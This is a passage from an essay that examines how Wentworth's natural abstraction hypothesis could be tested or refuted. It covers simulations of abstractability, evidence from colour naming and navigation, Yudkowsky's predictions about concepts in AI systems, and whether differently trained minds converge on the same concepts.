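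Rule 90 shows why that isn't strong evidence for abstractability. If you keep only every second cell and every second step, the remaining cells also follow rule 90. This is a coarse description in Israeli and Goldenfeld's sense, even though rule 90 sends 1,000-bit patterns any distance intact. Such a description has to predict its own coarse cells, but it doesn't have to be small or retain everything relevant far away.

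*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Benjamin Machta, Ricky Chachra, Mark Transtrum and James Sethna, 2013) examines how much the details of a system's laws matter at large scales. In one of its models, particles hop along a line, and seven parameters set the rates of hops of different lengths. Machta and his colleagues used a quantity called Fisher information to calculate how precisely observations could determine each combination of parameters. You can measure all seven parameters by watching single hops, but if you wait for many hops before looking, only a few combinations still matter much: the overall rate at which the number of particles changes, the average drift and the speed of spreading. They found a similar pattern in a model of a magnet observed at increasingly coarse resolution.

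This helps explain why simple laws work in science, which is close to Wentworth's own argument for abstractability. But the compression applies to the parameters rather than the state, so two glasses can obey the same few laws and still have billions of atoms in different places. The result therefore fits abstractability well but doesn't test it.

### What happened to the planned simulations

Wentworth published the first of his planned simulations, a simplified one, in *Computing Natural Abstractions* in April 2021, the same month as his announcement. It used a network of 50,000 variables on a plane. Each variable was a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus random noise, so the network was roughly like a solid object whose atoms jostle one another. He picked small neighbourhoods far apart, two of which contained 109 and 129 variables, and calculated how many independent combinations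 of variables in one neighbourhood correlated with the variables in another.

The summary needed at most seven variables, and probably three. For a third neighbourhood it needed at most eight, and probably three. Two of the three summary variables were nearly the same in both cases, with correlations of about 0.996, so largely the same summary worked for two different distant regions. When Wentworth enlarged a neighbourhood, the number of variables on its boundary grew but the size of the summary did not. This is the result we would expect if the world abstracts well, and the test could have given a different one.

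The count is uncertain ("at most seven, probably three") because Wentworth treated very small correlations as rounding error. He also ranked the combinations by covariance, which depends on the scale of the variables. A combination that varies little can have a tiny covariance and still carry real information, so mutual information would have been a better measure.

Wentworth also tried the experiment on random networks with no spatial layout, where almost everything is a few steps from everything else. He would not have expected these networks to abstract well, but they did. Their summaries had about 10 or 12 variables, although they often didn't match between regions. A defender could take this to mean that abstractability is even more robust than Wentworth thought. It could equally mean that simple systems of this type nearly always produce short summaries, which would make the original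 result weaker evidence about the physical world.

The plan was to extend the method to more realistic systems, but chaos prevented it. The method treats a system as approximately linear within a small region. According to Wentworth's September update, the approach was a "nonstarter" because looking at a small region doesn't reveal which information chaos will destroy. Brute force was also impractical, since a complete table of probabilities for just 100 patches of wood with ten possible states each would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. When a volunteer tried a related calculation on simulated particles joined by springs, the numbers exploded even when the objects looked stable, and Wentworth suspected chaos at the microscopic level.

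Wentworth had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in simulated environments by the time of *The Plan* (2022), but he reported that this "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had each tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. But an attempt to find "local" abstractions inside an image-generating neural network had gone quite well. He had not written up either experiment. He also said that theory running ahead of practice can be a warning sign that the theory is losing touch with reality.

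The Game of Life result is hard to interpret, because the method may have been poor or this automaton, which has no noise, may really not abstract well. Without a description of what Wentworth and Andrade tried, the result shouldn't count for or against the hypothesis. Wentworth's later work was mostly theoretical, especially on natural latents, and the 2025 update still describes the search for the next theoretical foothold. The realistic simulation he proposed in 2021 as the test of abstractability has not appeared.

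### Refuting the claim or limiting it

The most direct refutation would come from simulating ordinary things such as water, wood, air and living tissue, and measuring how the summary grows as region *A* gets larger. Researchers would fix the patches, the distance and the tolerance beforehand, then double the size of *A* several times. Abstractability predicts that the summary will grow much more slowly than the region, as it did in Wentworth's linear network. If a system's summary doubled every time the region doubled, and remained nearly as large as the region, that system would not abstract at that distance.

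One such system wouldn't refute a claim about most systems, so the experimenter also needs a rule for choosing which systems to test. Suppose 35 out of 50 systems chosen at random fail. If no more than half of all systems failed, a result at least that bad would occur at most about once in 300 such samples. But the result depends on the population sampled. Most of the ordinary matter in the universe is thin, hot gas or plasma, so a sample weighted by mass would probably pass easily. A sample of nouns from a dictionary, which is closer to what alignment researchers care about, would include genes, books, laws and languages, and could do much worse.

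Other results would limit the claim and make it less useful without refuting it. DNA and printed text already show that some systems carry a lot of detail over long distances. A simulation might show that typical summaries need hundreds of variables, rather than the three needed in the standard examples, or that they are short only at distances that mostly don't interest people. An algorithm's failure to find a short summary would be even weaker evidence against the claim, unless the algorithm had already found the known summaries in other systems.

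All this assumes that the claim is about most systems. Wentworth's announcement begins with that wording but ends by saying only that the physical world "contains subsystems" with small summaries. Wentworth's slides say that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional", which lets the investigator choose the systems after examining them. Under either wording, the 15 systems that passed would be enough to make the claim true.

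## What would show that human concepts are not the natural ones?

Human-compatibility is the claim that the world's low-dimensional summaries include the concepts people use. It could be false even if the world has many such summaries. The claim is easiest to test one concept at a time. A concept passes if someone could recover it from those summaries without any information about human biology or culture.

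Suppose researchers measure a large part of the physical world and compute its summaries, *S*. Let *C* be people's verdicts on which of many objects are trees, and let *B* be a complete description of human bodies, history and customs. The uncertainty that *S* leaves about the verdicts, in bits, has two parts:

*H*(*C*|*S*) = *I*(*C*;*B*|*S*) + *H*(*C*|*S*,*B*)

Facts about humans would remove the first part but not the second, which includes careless answers. If the first part is large for a concept, the claim fails for that concept.

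A detailed summary also determines unnatural concepts, such as "heavier than a cat and within a mile of a river". So a natural concept must also be easy to find in *S*, for instance as a single variable that can be identified from a few labelled examples.

### Trees and justice

A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 announcement thought that "tree" would be much more recoverable than "justice". To be recoverable, a concept must depend mostly on the thing it describes, and little on the history or biology of its users. Game theory may supply some natural concepts related to justice, since any agents who trade must deal with cheats. But the commenter expected human ideas of justice to depend heavily on innate social instincts, which are complicated and could easily have evolved differently.

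One could test this with simulated traders who can cheat and punish but have no human instincts. If the summaries of many such societies included a variable that matched people's verdicts about justice, the commenter would be wrong. If the summaries included only "punishes cheats", and people's verdicts also depended on need, effort and intention, then much of the human concept would have to come from *B*.

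"Tree" is a weaker example of a natural concept than it seems. An oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine, so a program that grouped plants by their DNA would not put the trees together, though one that grouped them by height and woodiness probably would. A defender of the hypothesis can reasonably say that "tree" summarises how a plant stands, burns and casts shade, whatever its ancestry, but they should say so before seeing which measurements reproduce the human category.

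People are also part of the physical world, which matters for concepts like "law". Wentworth argues that laws are natural abstractions in a nontrivial sense. Many police officers, courts and citizens act on the same laws, so an alien who watched them would need to represent the laws. Changing the laws requires changing the behavior of many other people, so nobody can do it just by thinking about the same data differently.

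Any concept that many people share leaves traces in their behaviour. If those traces count as evidence that the concept is natural, every widely shared concept will pass the test. Even classifying objects by the feast day on which they were made would pass, if a whole people did it. To test whether human concepts are the natural ones, researchers have to leave out the effects of people using those concepts.

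### Learning from a few examples

Wentworth's first check for whether a concept is natural is whether people can usually work out what he means from a few examples, without a formal definition. He argues from the number of possible concepts. A one-megabyte image has eight million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into "dog" and "not dog" is 2 raised to that power. Learning an arbitrary one of these rules would require a label for practically every image, but people learn what "dog" means from somewhere between one and five examples.

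A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so five labels can single out one of at most 32 equally likely rules, though a helpful teacher can do better by choosing good examples. The learner must therefore start with a very short list of candidates that is nearly the same as the teacher's. Wentworth concludes that most of the learning happens without labels, as people notice patterns in the world that other people also notice.

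The check is good evidence for a shared list, but the list could come from shared human biases. Young children, for example, tend to extend a new noun to objects of the same shape. If evolution had given everyone the same arbitrary preferences about how to group things, people would still understand each other after a few examples. "Cute" passes the check easily, though it probably depends on how humans respond to babies. Students need months to grasp "entropy", so it fails the check even though it is one of the better candidates for a natural abstraction.

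A commenter on *The Plan* (2025) suggested another human explanation for why people's high-level descriptions are so simple: our "feeble human minds" can't track many interacting causes at once. Maxwell's curve, which shows how much each extra variable adds, could test this. If the curve drops sharply at about the point where human descriptions stop, the descriptions are short because of how the world is structured. If a hundred more variables would each add nearly as much as the last one people use, the limit comes from human minds, and people have to choose what to leave out. That choice could depend on what they value.

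An experimenter could separate the world's structure from human bias more directly by making them conflict. Two groups of volunteers would spend several hours watching unfamiliar animated creatures, with no labels. For one group, a creature's shape would predict what it eats, how it moves and what sound it makes, while its pattern of spots would predict nothing. For the other group, the roles of shape and spots would be reversed. The experimenter would then point to three creatures with the same shape and the same spots, call each a "dax", and ask which others are daxes.

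If each group goes by the feature that was predictive in its own world, people are following the world's structure, whereas if both groups go by shape, they are following a bias. If the result is mixed, the experimenter could vary the hours of watching to measure how much data it takes to overcome the bias. A bias that survived any realistic amount of data would count against Wentworth's view that data outweigh most priors. Even if people followed the world's structure in this experiment, the concepts they actually have, such as "justice", might not have come about in this way.

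### Navigators and colour names

Comparing cultures can show how much human concepts vary while human brains stay nearly the same. The navigators in Kaj Sotala's example imagine a third island and track its position against the stars. (Sotala called them Polynesian, but the best-known accounts of this method come from the Caroline Islands in Micronesia.) The third island is sometimes entirely imaginary, so it can't be a refuge in case of trouble, as some anthropologists thought.

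The two ways of navigating are mathematically closer than this confusion suggests. Suppose a canoe sails 100 miles due north, and the reference island lies 50 miles east of the halfway point. The island is to the north-east at departure, due east halfway and to the south-east on arrival. Each bearing in between corresponds to exactly one point on the route, so a navigator who imagines the island moving past a stationary canoe has the same information about the canoe's progress as one who plots the moving canoe on a chart.

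Navigation therefore counts against the claim that people store information in the same form, but it does little to show that they use different information. A short translation between the forms existed, yet trained observers had great trouble finding it even though they also had human brains.

There is much more data on colour. In the World Color Survey, fieldworkers asked speakers of 110 unwritten languages, about 25 for most languages, to name the colours of 330 chips. In *Resolving the Question of Color Naming Universals* (2003), Paul Kay and Terry Regier located the centre of each colour term and measured how closely the centres from different languages clustered. For comparison, they made 1,000 artificial datasets by rotating each language's terms around the colour wheel by a random amount. The real terms clustered more tightly than those in any artificial dataset.

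In *World Color Survey Color Naming Reveals Universal Motifs and Their Within-Language Diversity* (2009), Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown sorted 2,367 of the speakers by how they divided up the chips. They found only three to six basic systems, which appeared in unrelated languages around the world. Speakers of the same language often used different systems, so culture did not fully determine which one a person used.

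Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018) offered an explanation in *Efficient Compression in Color Naming and Its Evolution*. Their model balances how much information a vocabulary has to carry against how accurately a listener can reconstruct the colour. If *M* is the colour the speaker has in mind, *W* is the word and *U* is the colour the listener has to identify, the best vocabulary minimises

*I*(*M*;*W*) − β *I*(*W*;*U*)

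where β sets the value of accuracy. The languages in the survey came close to the best possible trade-off, and small changes in β accounted for much of the difference between them.

We would expect all three results if the world offered a small number of good ways to name colours. But the model measures colours in a space that researchers fitted to human vision. Human eyes reduce the spectrum of light to the responses of three types of cone, while most birds have four. Two surfaces that look different to a bird can therefore look identical to us, and our eyes discard the difference before we name a colour. A colour vocabulary that is efficient for human eyes could be very inefficient for other eyes.

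Edward Gibson and colleagues (2017), in *Color Naming Across Languages Reflects Color Use*, found that speakers of all 110 languages in the study communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones. In a large collection of photographs, objects also tended to have warmer colours than their backgrounds. This suggests that the world, and not only the eye, shapes colour vocabulary. But human observers had picked out the objects as the interesting parts of the pictures, so the pattern may partly reflect human interests.

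For a cleaner test, researchers would record the full spectra of light from many landscapes and, without modelling human vision, look for the few variables that best predict other things, such as whether a fruit is ripe or a leaf is alive. Colour terms would pass the test for human-compatibility if the boundaries between red, yellow, green and blue appeared in those variables, but would fail if the boundaries appeared only after the researchers added human cones to the model, however similar the terms are across cultures.

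### Do cultures choose from a fixed set?

Defenders can extend McDougall's reply about navigators to all such cultural differences by saying that cultures select from one discrete set of abstractions that the environment determines. The colour data fit this reply quite well, but the reply needs to rule out some possible findings.

If only a few systems of concepts are natural, surveys of different cultures should soon stop finding new ones. For example, if there were six equally common ways to name colours, a survey of 30 cultures, each with one system, would have a (5/6)³⁰, or about 0.4%, chance of missing any given one. If the eightieth and hundredth cultures were still adding new systems, the set would have to be much larger than six, or include many rare systems.

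Discreteness also predicts gaps between concepts. If many cultures' boundaries for a concept were spread evenly between two extremes, that would refute discreteness for that concept. The evidence from colour is mixed. The efficient vocabularies in Zaslavsky and colleagues' model have soft boundaries that shift gradually as β changes, but new categories emerge through abrupt transitions. Defenders could count these transitions as the predicted gaps, though sceptics could reply that the gradual shifts form a continuum.

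The most demanding test would be to derive the set from the environment alone. A researcher would use facts about the sea, the sky and boats to list the workable ways to navigate, and only then read the anthropology of navigation. If a widely used method were missing from the list, that would refute the reply, at least for that list.

### The circularity objection

Human concepts may influence the test before it begins. Wentworth's proposed final test was to point an abstraction-finding tool at the real world and see whether it returned concepts that people recognise. But people are good at recognising things, so if the tool returned a vague cluster of tall, brown, leafy objects, a hopeful researcher would call it "tree". If it returned something nobody could name, the same researcher might conclude that the tool needed more work.

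Blind judging would help show whether computed summaries match human concepts. Researchers could mix 50 computed summaries with 50 decoys of similar complexity, then ask judges who don't know which is which to name the human concept that each one matches, if they can. If the judges name 40 of the real summaries and five of the decoys, the match is real. If they name 40 of each, the result is not evidence of a match, because the judges found human concepts in the decoys just as often.

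The other form of the objection is that the definitions are circular. Wentworth wants to define "dog" by the general properties of dogs, but finding those properties seems to require knowing which animals are dogs. He answers that a circular definition can still determine what it defines. The equations *x* = *y* + 1 and *y* = *x* − 1 define each variable by the other and determine neither, because they are the same equation written twice. But *x* = *y* + 1 and *y* = *x*/2 are also circular, and they have exactly one solution, *x* = 2 and *y* = 1.

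Clustering programs work in the second way. They start with a tentative grouping of the animals, calculate each group's typical properties, use those properties to reassign the animals, and repeat until the groups stop changing. There may be several stable groupings, but usually only a few.

This solves the problem of defining the group, but a critic pointed out that someone still has to choose which properties to measure. We look at fur, barking and genomes because we already know what dogs are like, and we could measure endlessly many other things. Wentworth agrees that the choice of properties is a separate problem. He answers that natural clusters should appear under almost any reasonable choice. For example, you get dogs whether you group animals by their DNA or by their faces and fur.

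Dogs are a convincing example of a natural concept because they still cluster together when different properties are measured. Trees cluster by height and woodiness but not by DNA, so either "tree" is less natural than its popularity as an example suggests, or some choices of property don't count. The fair test is to draw the measurements at random from a long list compiled without the concept in mind, repeat this many times, and report how often the cluster reappears.

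### Concepts and words

Wentworth replies to arguments from language that the hypothesis is about concepts, and that words are only a useful guide to them. The same word can refer to different natural abstractions in different contexts. Danish, for example, uses *træ* for both trees and wood, but Danes can still tell the two apart.

Definitions are an even worse guide. When people first saw under a microscope that wood is made of cells, they learned something new about a concept they already had, and they still counted the same things as trees.

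Sotala's example from American property law is harder. Landowners traditionally owned everything above their land to an indefinite height, until aeroplanes made that inconvenient and the law changed. Sotala thinks the concept of ownership itself changed to suit what people wanted to do. Wentworth thinks people had defined their concept badly and then corrected the definition. The next such technology could test these views. Wentworth is right if surveys from before its arrival show that people already had firm intuitions about the new cases, and the law later changed to match them. Sotala is right if the intuitions themselves shift once the technology becomes useful.

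The distinction between concepts and words is legitimate. But the few-examples check is evidence about how people learn *words*, so a defender who counts it in favour of the hypothesis can't dismiss differences between languages on the ground that words don't matter. Both are indirect evidence, and researchers can supplement them with tests that don't involve naming.

Jonathan Winawer and colleagues (2007) ran such a test in *Russian Blues Reveal Effects of Language on Color Discrimination*. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Russian speakers were quicker to tell two blues apart when they fell on opposite sides of this boundary, and English speakers were not. The Russian speakers lost this advantage while rehearsing a string of digits. This suggests that they had been silently using the words, and that speakers of the two languages perceive the colors in much the same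 way, which favors Wentworth's hypothesis. If the advantage had persisted during the rehearsal, it would have been better evidence that different languages produce different concepts.

### Values and the things people value

Human-compatibility applies more easily to the things people care about than to their values. People can share the *inputs* to their values and still have different values, like the two neighbours who disagree about an oak. Wentworth doubts whether the values themselves are natural, mainly because they differ so much between distant cultures. Such differences don't refute human-compatibility as long as the people who disagree understand what they are disagreeing about.

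McDougall considers the argument that evolution assembled human values from more or less random rules of thumb, so they are unlikely to have a short description. He replies that evolution assembled trees in much the same way, yet "tree" seems to be a natural concept. The example shows that a messy history doesn't rule out a short description, but it gives no reason to expect one for values.

The line between values and inputs is also less clear than the oak example suggests. In the comments on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), one participant noted that much of what people ultimately value is their own experience, such as being happy or free of pain. These experiences are inputs to human values, but they are facts about human minds. If they could not be recovered without *B*, that would count against the claim about inputs, and a defender couldn't dismiss it as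 a disagreement over values.

### Yudkowsky's graded prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first AI alignment researchers, expects AI systems to share some kinds of human concepts more than others. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right to do so. Yudkowsky replied that he expects some noticeable agreement on concepts that only serve to predict the natural world, and that finding thoughts about electrons in an AI system wouldn't surprise him. He expects less agreement on concepts tied to action, and much less on *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

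His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Whether something is easy to understand depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI system might have nothing like human effort. Another participant gave "appealing" as another reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. Yudkowsky regards human values as heavily reflective, along with *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. If he is right, AI systems will share only the human concepts that matter least for alignment.

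Several people questioned the category of reflective concepts. One argued that you can turn any reflective concept into an ordinary one by adding facts about the speaker. For example, what is "easy for humans to understand" is a fact about humans, which an alien could learn the way we learn what a species of bird finds easy. Wentworth later made a similar argument. He agreed that an AI system wouldn't apply "easy to understand" to its own thinking the way people do, but thought it might well need the concept to predict people. He also doubted that corrigibility is reflective at all.

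Yudkowsky's later prediction is that some human concepts are more likely than others to have counterparts in an AI, so no single discovery can settle it. He said that finding a concept of electrons "wouldn't surprise" him, which is compatible with not finding one, and he added that "easy to understand" might be general enough to have a counterpart after all. His 2022 description of AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", which Wentworth quotes, ruled out much more. A clear, translatable concept of an electron in an AI system would count against the 2022 description but not against the later prediction.

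To test the gradient, people on both sides would sort perhaps 150 concepts into the three classes and discard any they couldn't agree on. "Marriage" might be dropped, for example, since a priest and a registrar can disagree about whether the same couple is married. Researchers would then measure how closely an AI system's version of each concept matches the human one, and divide by how closely two people's versions match each other. Without that correction, reflective concepts could score badly just because people differ over what is appealing. The prediction succeeds if the corrected scores fall clearly from the first class to the third, and fails if they are level or if reflective concepts match best.

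A system trained on human writing could pass the test just by learning what people mean by "appealing" as a fact about people. A better test would use a system that has never seen human text.

A milder version of the test can be done without AI. People who have been deaf or blind from birth have different senses and partly different ways of acting, but they can learn the same physics as anyone else. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, their concepts should match other people's almost perfectly for electrons and somewhat less well for actions that depend on the missing sense. The test can't go much further, because their brains are still human, and he expects having a human brain to matter most for reflective concepts.

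## What would show that different minds do not converge?

Two minds may have different abstractions without refuting convergence, because the hypothesis may allow for the cause of the difference. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood asked when such a difference should count, and considered four things that two minds might need to share before we expect their abstractions to match: senses, environment, constraints and selection pressures, and goals. He argued that if the hypothesis requires similarity in all four, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds think alike. He thinks that when minds do converge, it is almost entirely because they resemble each other rather than because of how the world is.

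Wentworth replied in the comments that the hypothesis requires only a shared environment. He expects capable enough minds to converge despite differences in the other three.

### Environment and senses

Harwood and Wentworth agree that a missing concept counts as evidence only if the mind has been in an environment where it could learn the concept. Wentworth's example is a person who has never seen snow, and Harwood's is a Sentinel Islander who has never seen a laptop. If the islander moved to a city, programmed on a laptop for ten hours a day and still didn't form the concept, Harwood would conclude that "laptop" is not a natural abstraction. An experimenter still has to decide what counts as sharing an environment, since a gull and a crab on the same beach encounter quite different things.

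Harwood and Wentworth disagree about how differences in senses affect convergence. Harwood thinks someone who could only smell would presumably form different abstractions from someone who could only see. Wentworth thinks minds with different senses can still converge, but the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but all of these became useful abstractions as human capabilities grew.

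Another commenter brought up Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but learned to speak. Radio is better evidence of convergence, because Keller's teachers already had the concepts she learned, whereas humans learned about radio waves without being taught by anyone who could sense them.

Harwood's two cameras could provide a test. Suppose the system with the black-and-white camera can pick up pieces of coloured glass and look through them, and that colour would help it predict which berries are ripe. Blue objects look much darker than red ones through red glass, so the system could discover that surfaces differ in a way it can't see directly. If it did well at most other things but never formed an abstraction like "blue", that would count against Wentworth's view.

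### The pixel game

Harwood invented a small game to examine constraints and goals. The board is 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. The player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the pixel under the cursor. After a million steps, the player scores one point for every black pixel in the top half and one for every white pixel in the bottom half. Then a new game starts with a random board.

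A player with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for each square and colour, 72 in all. A player whose training penalises long programs will probably sort the squares into "top half" and "bottom half" instead, which reduces the 72 instructions to four. Both players get a perfect score, but only the second uses an abstraction. Harwood expects defenders of the hypothesis to attribute this to the difference in selection pressure.

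To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood then compares two systems that both need short programs. System A plays by the original scoring rule. System B scores a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the 4-by-4 square in the middle. He expects A to learn "top half" and "bottom half", and B to learn "rim" and "middle".

| Part of the board | Pixels | A wants | B wants |
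|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, middle square | 8 | Black | Black |
| Top half, rim | 10 | Black | White |
| Bottom half, middle square | 8 | White | Black |
| Bottom half, rim | 10 | White | White |

These abstractions share no information. In each half, 8 of the 18 pixels are in the middle square, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help you predict whether it is on the rim. A board that is perfect for A earns B 18 points, which is the average for a random board.

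Wentworth called a lack of convergence across different pressures, constraints and goals "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. But he said this counts only if the pressures and goals reward fairly general capabilities and the systems actually acquire them. The pixel game doesn't reward general capabilities, since a few lines of code can play it perfectly.

He also allows that a mind could do without natural abstractions. It could simulate everything in full detail, which would be correct but take an enormous amount of computation, or it could use a poor abstraction and make mistakes. He claims only that reasoning that is correct and takes little computation goes through natural abstractions. On a board with 36 squares, full simulation takes only 72 instructions, so a mind has little reason to avoid it.

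Another problem is that the game's world contains nothing to abstract. If each pixel starts out black or white independently of the others, no pixel carries information about any other. The concept "top half" matters only because of the scoring rule. The game therefore tests convergence in a world where abstractability is false.

A fairer version would give the board some structure. Before each game, one coin toss decides whether the top half will be mostly black or mostly white, and another does the same for the bottom half. Each pixel then has a 90% chance of being the color chosen for its half. Each player sees three pixels in each half and bets on the rest. A earns points only for pixels in the left half, and B only for pixels on the rim. If the three visible pixels in one half are all black, the odds are 729 to 1 that the toss made that half mostly black. Both players now need to estimate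 the results of the same two tosses, although neither player's scoring depends on the division into top and bottom halves. If B bet as well as possible but had no internal variable for either toss, that would be a real failure of convergence.

Wentworth has used a similar argument about gases. Someone might care only about where one particular molecule will be much later. Pressure and temperature are of very little use for predicting this, but chaos makes the gas's other details useless too, so pressure, temperature and volume still contain whatever usable information there is. An unusual goal can lead a mind to ignore the natural abstractions, but in this case there are no better ones for it to use. The argument doesn't apply to Harwood's original game, where the player sees every pixel and no information is lost to noise.

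### Two players on one board

Another commenter replied to Harwood by imagining both systems on the same board. Pixels that System A turns black on the upper rim would then keep turning white again. To predict this, A needs the concepts "rim" and "middle", and B needs "top half" and "bottom half" for the same reason. If both systems can learn well enough, they should end up with all four concepts despite their different goals.

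This is a good counterexample to Harwood's claim that minds need similar goals to share abstractions. It also leads to the testable prediction that A should learn "rim" when it plays against B but not when it plays alone.

But the reply makes the concepts natural only by counting the players as part of nature, and the commenter acknowledged that the answer depends on where you draw this boundary. None of the four concepts is natural if nature is only the board. Counting the players has the same problem as calling feast-day categories natural because a whole people uses them, which is that arbitrary concepts would qualify too. If B were replaced with a player that cares about 18 pixels chosen at random, A would have to learn that set as well.

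Harwood anticipated part of this with his example of honeybees, which dance to tell other bees where food is. People can understand the dance, but only because researchers wanted to know what bees communicate and spent years studying it. Understanding another mind's concepts is weaker evidence for convergence than arriving at them independently. Such understanding would still be useful for alignment, because people need to understand an AI system's concepts, however they do it.

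### How capable is capable enough?

Under the *capability condition*, only fairly general minds should converge, and some version of this condition is clearly reasonable. To use Harwood's example, a tarantula would have no good concept of Bulgaria even if it watched lectures on Bulgarian history, and nobody would count this against the hypothesis.

The condition becomes circular if defenders judge capability by whether a mind has the expected concepts, because any network that lacked one would then count as incapable rather than as evidence against convergence. Wentworth's wording makes this mistake easy, because he says that full generality requires being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in an environment. That is an interesting prediction about general minds, but using it to define them would make convergence true by definition.

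Researchers can avoid the circle by measuring what a mind can do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a general agent without mentioning concepts. It uses the agent's *regret*, the gap between how well the agent does and how well the best possible agent would do. An agent counts as general if its regret stays below a fixed limit on a large and varied set of goals, such as steering the environment into a chosen state.

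The paper proves that any such agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that researchers can extract this model from the agent's choices. As a simplified example, suppose you offer an agent two goals that depend on a sticky door. It achieves the first if the door opens at least *k* times in 100 tries, and the second if the door opens fewer than *k* times. A competent agent will choose the first goal when *k* is low and the second when *k* is high. The value of *k* at which it switches shows roughly how often it expects the door to open.

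The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a world model.

These theorems give a good measure of capability and show that capable agents must agree about a lot. But they establish agreement only about *predictions*. If two agents always make the same choices, the model extracted from each will be the same, even if one uses short summaries and the other an enormous table.

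Researchers also need a way to train general agents without rewarding particular concepts. Wentworth has suggested one way, a game in which the player doesn't learn how to win until late in the game. Until then, the player has reason to gather resources and information and to build tools that will be useful whatever the goal turns out to be.

Any cut-off for "capable enough" will be somewhat arbitrary, so comparing minds at many levels of capability is better. If Wentworth is right, minds with different goals should become more alike as their scores on unfamiliar tasks rise. A flat trend over a wide range of scores would count against him, unless he had already said that convergence begins above that range.

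### Speed, temperature and mixtures

Discreteness makes predictions even for less capable minds, which may use different subsets of the natural abstractions but shouldn't spread out along a continuum.

Take a simple mind that can remember only one number about a gear. The gear's speed ω and temperature *T* vary independently, and we measure each in units of its typical variation. The mind has to predict several quantities, each of the form *c*ω + *dT*. The number that minimises its total squared error is a mixture, ω cos θ + *T* sin θ, where

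tan 2θ = 2Σ*cd* / (Σ*c*² − Σ*d*²)

and the sums run over all the quantities it predicts. An angle of 0° means pure speed and 90° means pure temperature. (The equation has two solutions 90° apart, the best mixture and the worst.)

If every quantity depends on only one of the two variables, all the products *cd* are zero. The mind then remembers only speed or only temperature, whichever matters more to it. Gradually changing its goals doesn't affect the best summary until the other variable matters more, at which point the summary jumps to that variable.

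Quantities that depend on both variables can make the best summary a mixture of the two. Suppose the mind predicts ten quantities equal to ω, two equal to *T*, and one equal to ω + *T*. The best angle is about 7°, so the mind remembers almost pure speed. If eight quantities equal *T* instead of two, the angle is 22.5° and the best summary is roughly 0.92ω + 0.38*T*, a clear mixture. Whether abstractions are discrete therefore depends partly on how often the things worth predicting depend on only one variable.

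To look for a continuum, researchers could train 200 such systems with different goals and measure each one's angle. Discreteness predicts that the angles would cluster tightly near 0° and 90°. If they were spread evenly between these values, about 156 of the 200 would fall between 10° and 80°. A result like that would refute discreteness for this gear and these goals. Both sides would have to agree on the goals beforehand, because either side could choose goals that produced the result it wanted.

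A mind that can store two numbers can store mixtures of temperature and another quantity without losing information, so the researchers would have to change its internal variables one at a time to find out whether it treats temperature separately. It does if changing one variable affects only its predictions about heat.

Harwood's essay includes a different proposal, from a conversation with Alex Altair, that small changes to a mind's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, while large changes to its abstractions would require exponentially different goals. This would make "natural" measurable, but it isn't quite the same as discreteness. In the gear example, a tiny change in goals can change the summary completely when speed and temperature matter almost equally.

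### The same information without a translation

Two representations can contain the same information even when translating one into the other is hard, as with the encrypted gear speed. Chan, Lang and Jenner make this precise in *Natural Abstractions* with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse.

A likely example uses remainders. Dividing 3¹, 3², 3³, 3⁴, 3⁵ and 3⁶ by 7 leaves remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Each remainder appears once, so it determines the exponent, and with numbers this small you can look up the answer. If you replace 7 with a suitable 600-digit prime, a computer can still find the remainder in a few thousand multiplications, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the exponent from it.

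Suppose one mind stores a gear's speed as a whole number *x*, and another stores the remainder when 3 to the power *x* is divided by a certain large prime. Their mutual information is as high as possible, since each number determines the other. Translating from the first mind to the second takes a fraction of a second, but no known method can translate back in a practical amount of time. A test that measured only mutual information would show perfect convergence despite this difficulty.

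This extreme case is unlikely in a capable mind, because the mind has to use what it stores. To predict where a tooth will be one second later, the second mind would have to recover the speed with a reasonable amount of computation. Researchers who can run the mind could then calculate the speed from its predictions. This works less well for concepts that affect only the mind's private plans, and it doesn't tell researchers which internal variables to look at.

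A test of convergence has to limit the translator used to find one system's concepts in another. A large neural network used as the translator might learn to recognise trees from the other system's raw camera signal, even if that system had no concept of a tree. Researchers could allow only a simple translator, such as a weighted sum fitted to 1,000 examples, and test it in new situations. They should also try it on untrained networks. If it finds "tree" there equally often, the success comes from the translator or the raw input.

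### Two experiments from 2026

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared two networks that learned to find a goal in the same maze. The networks had the same inputs and goal, and their designs differed only in the output layers. One was trained with DQN, which learns how much reward to expect from each action, and the other with PPO, which mainly adjusts the choice of actions directly.

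Both networks solved the maze, but they organised it differently. DQN stored two places similarly if they had equivalent positions in the maze, so that you could swap them and relabel the directions without changing the problem. PPO stored two places similarly if the best next move was the same. These groupings are different, because only 5% of the pairs of places with the same best move were also equivalent in DQN's sense. A third method, which collects data as PPO does but learns expected rewards as DQN does, grouped places as DQN did, which suggests that the learning objective caused the difference.

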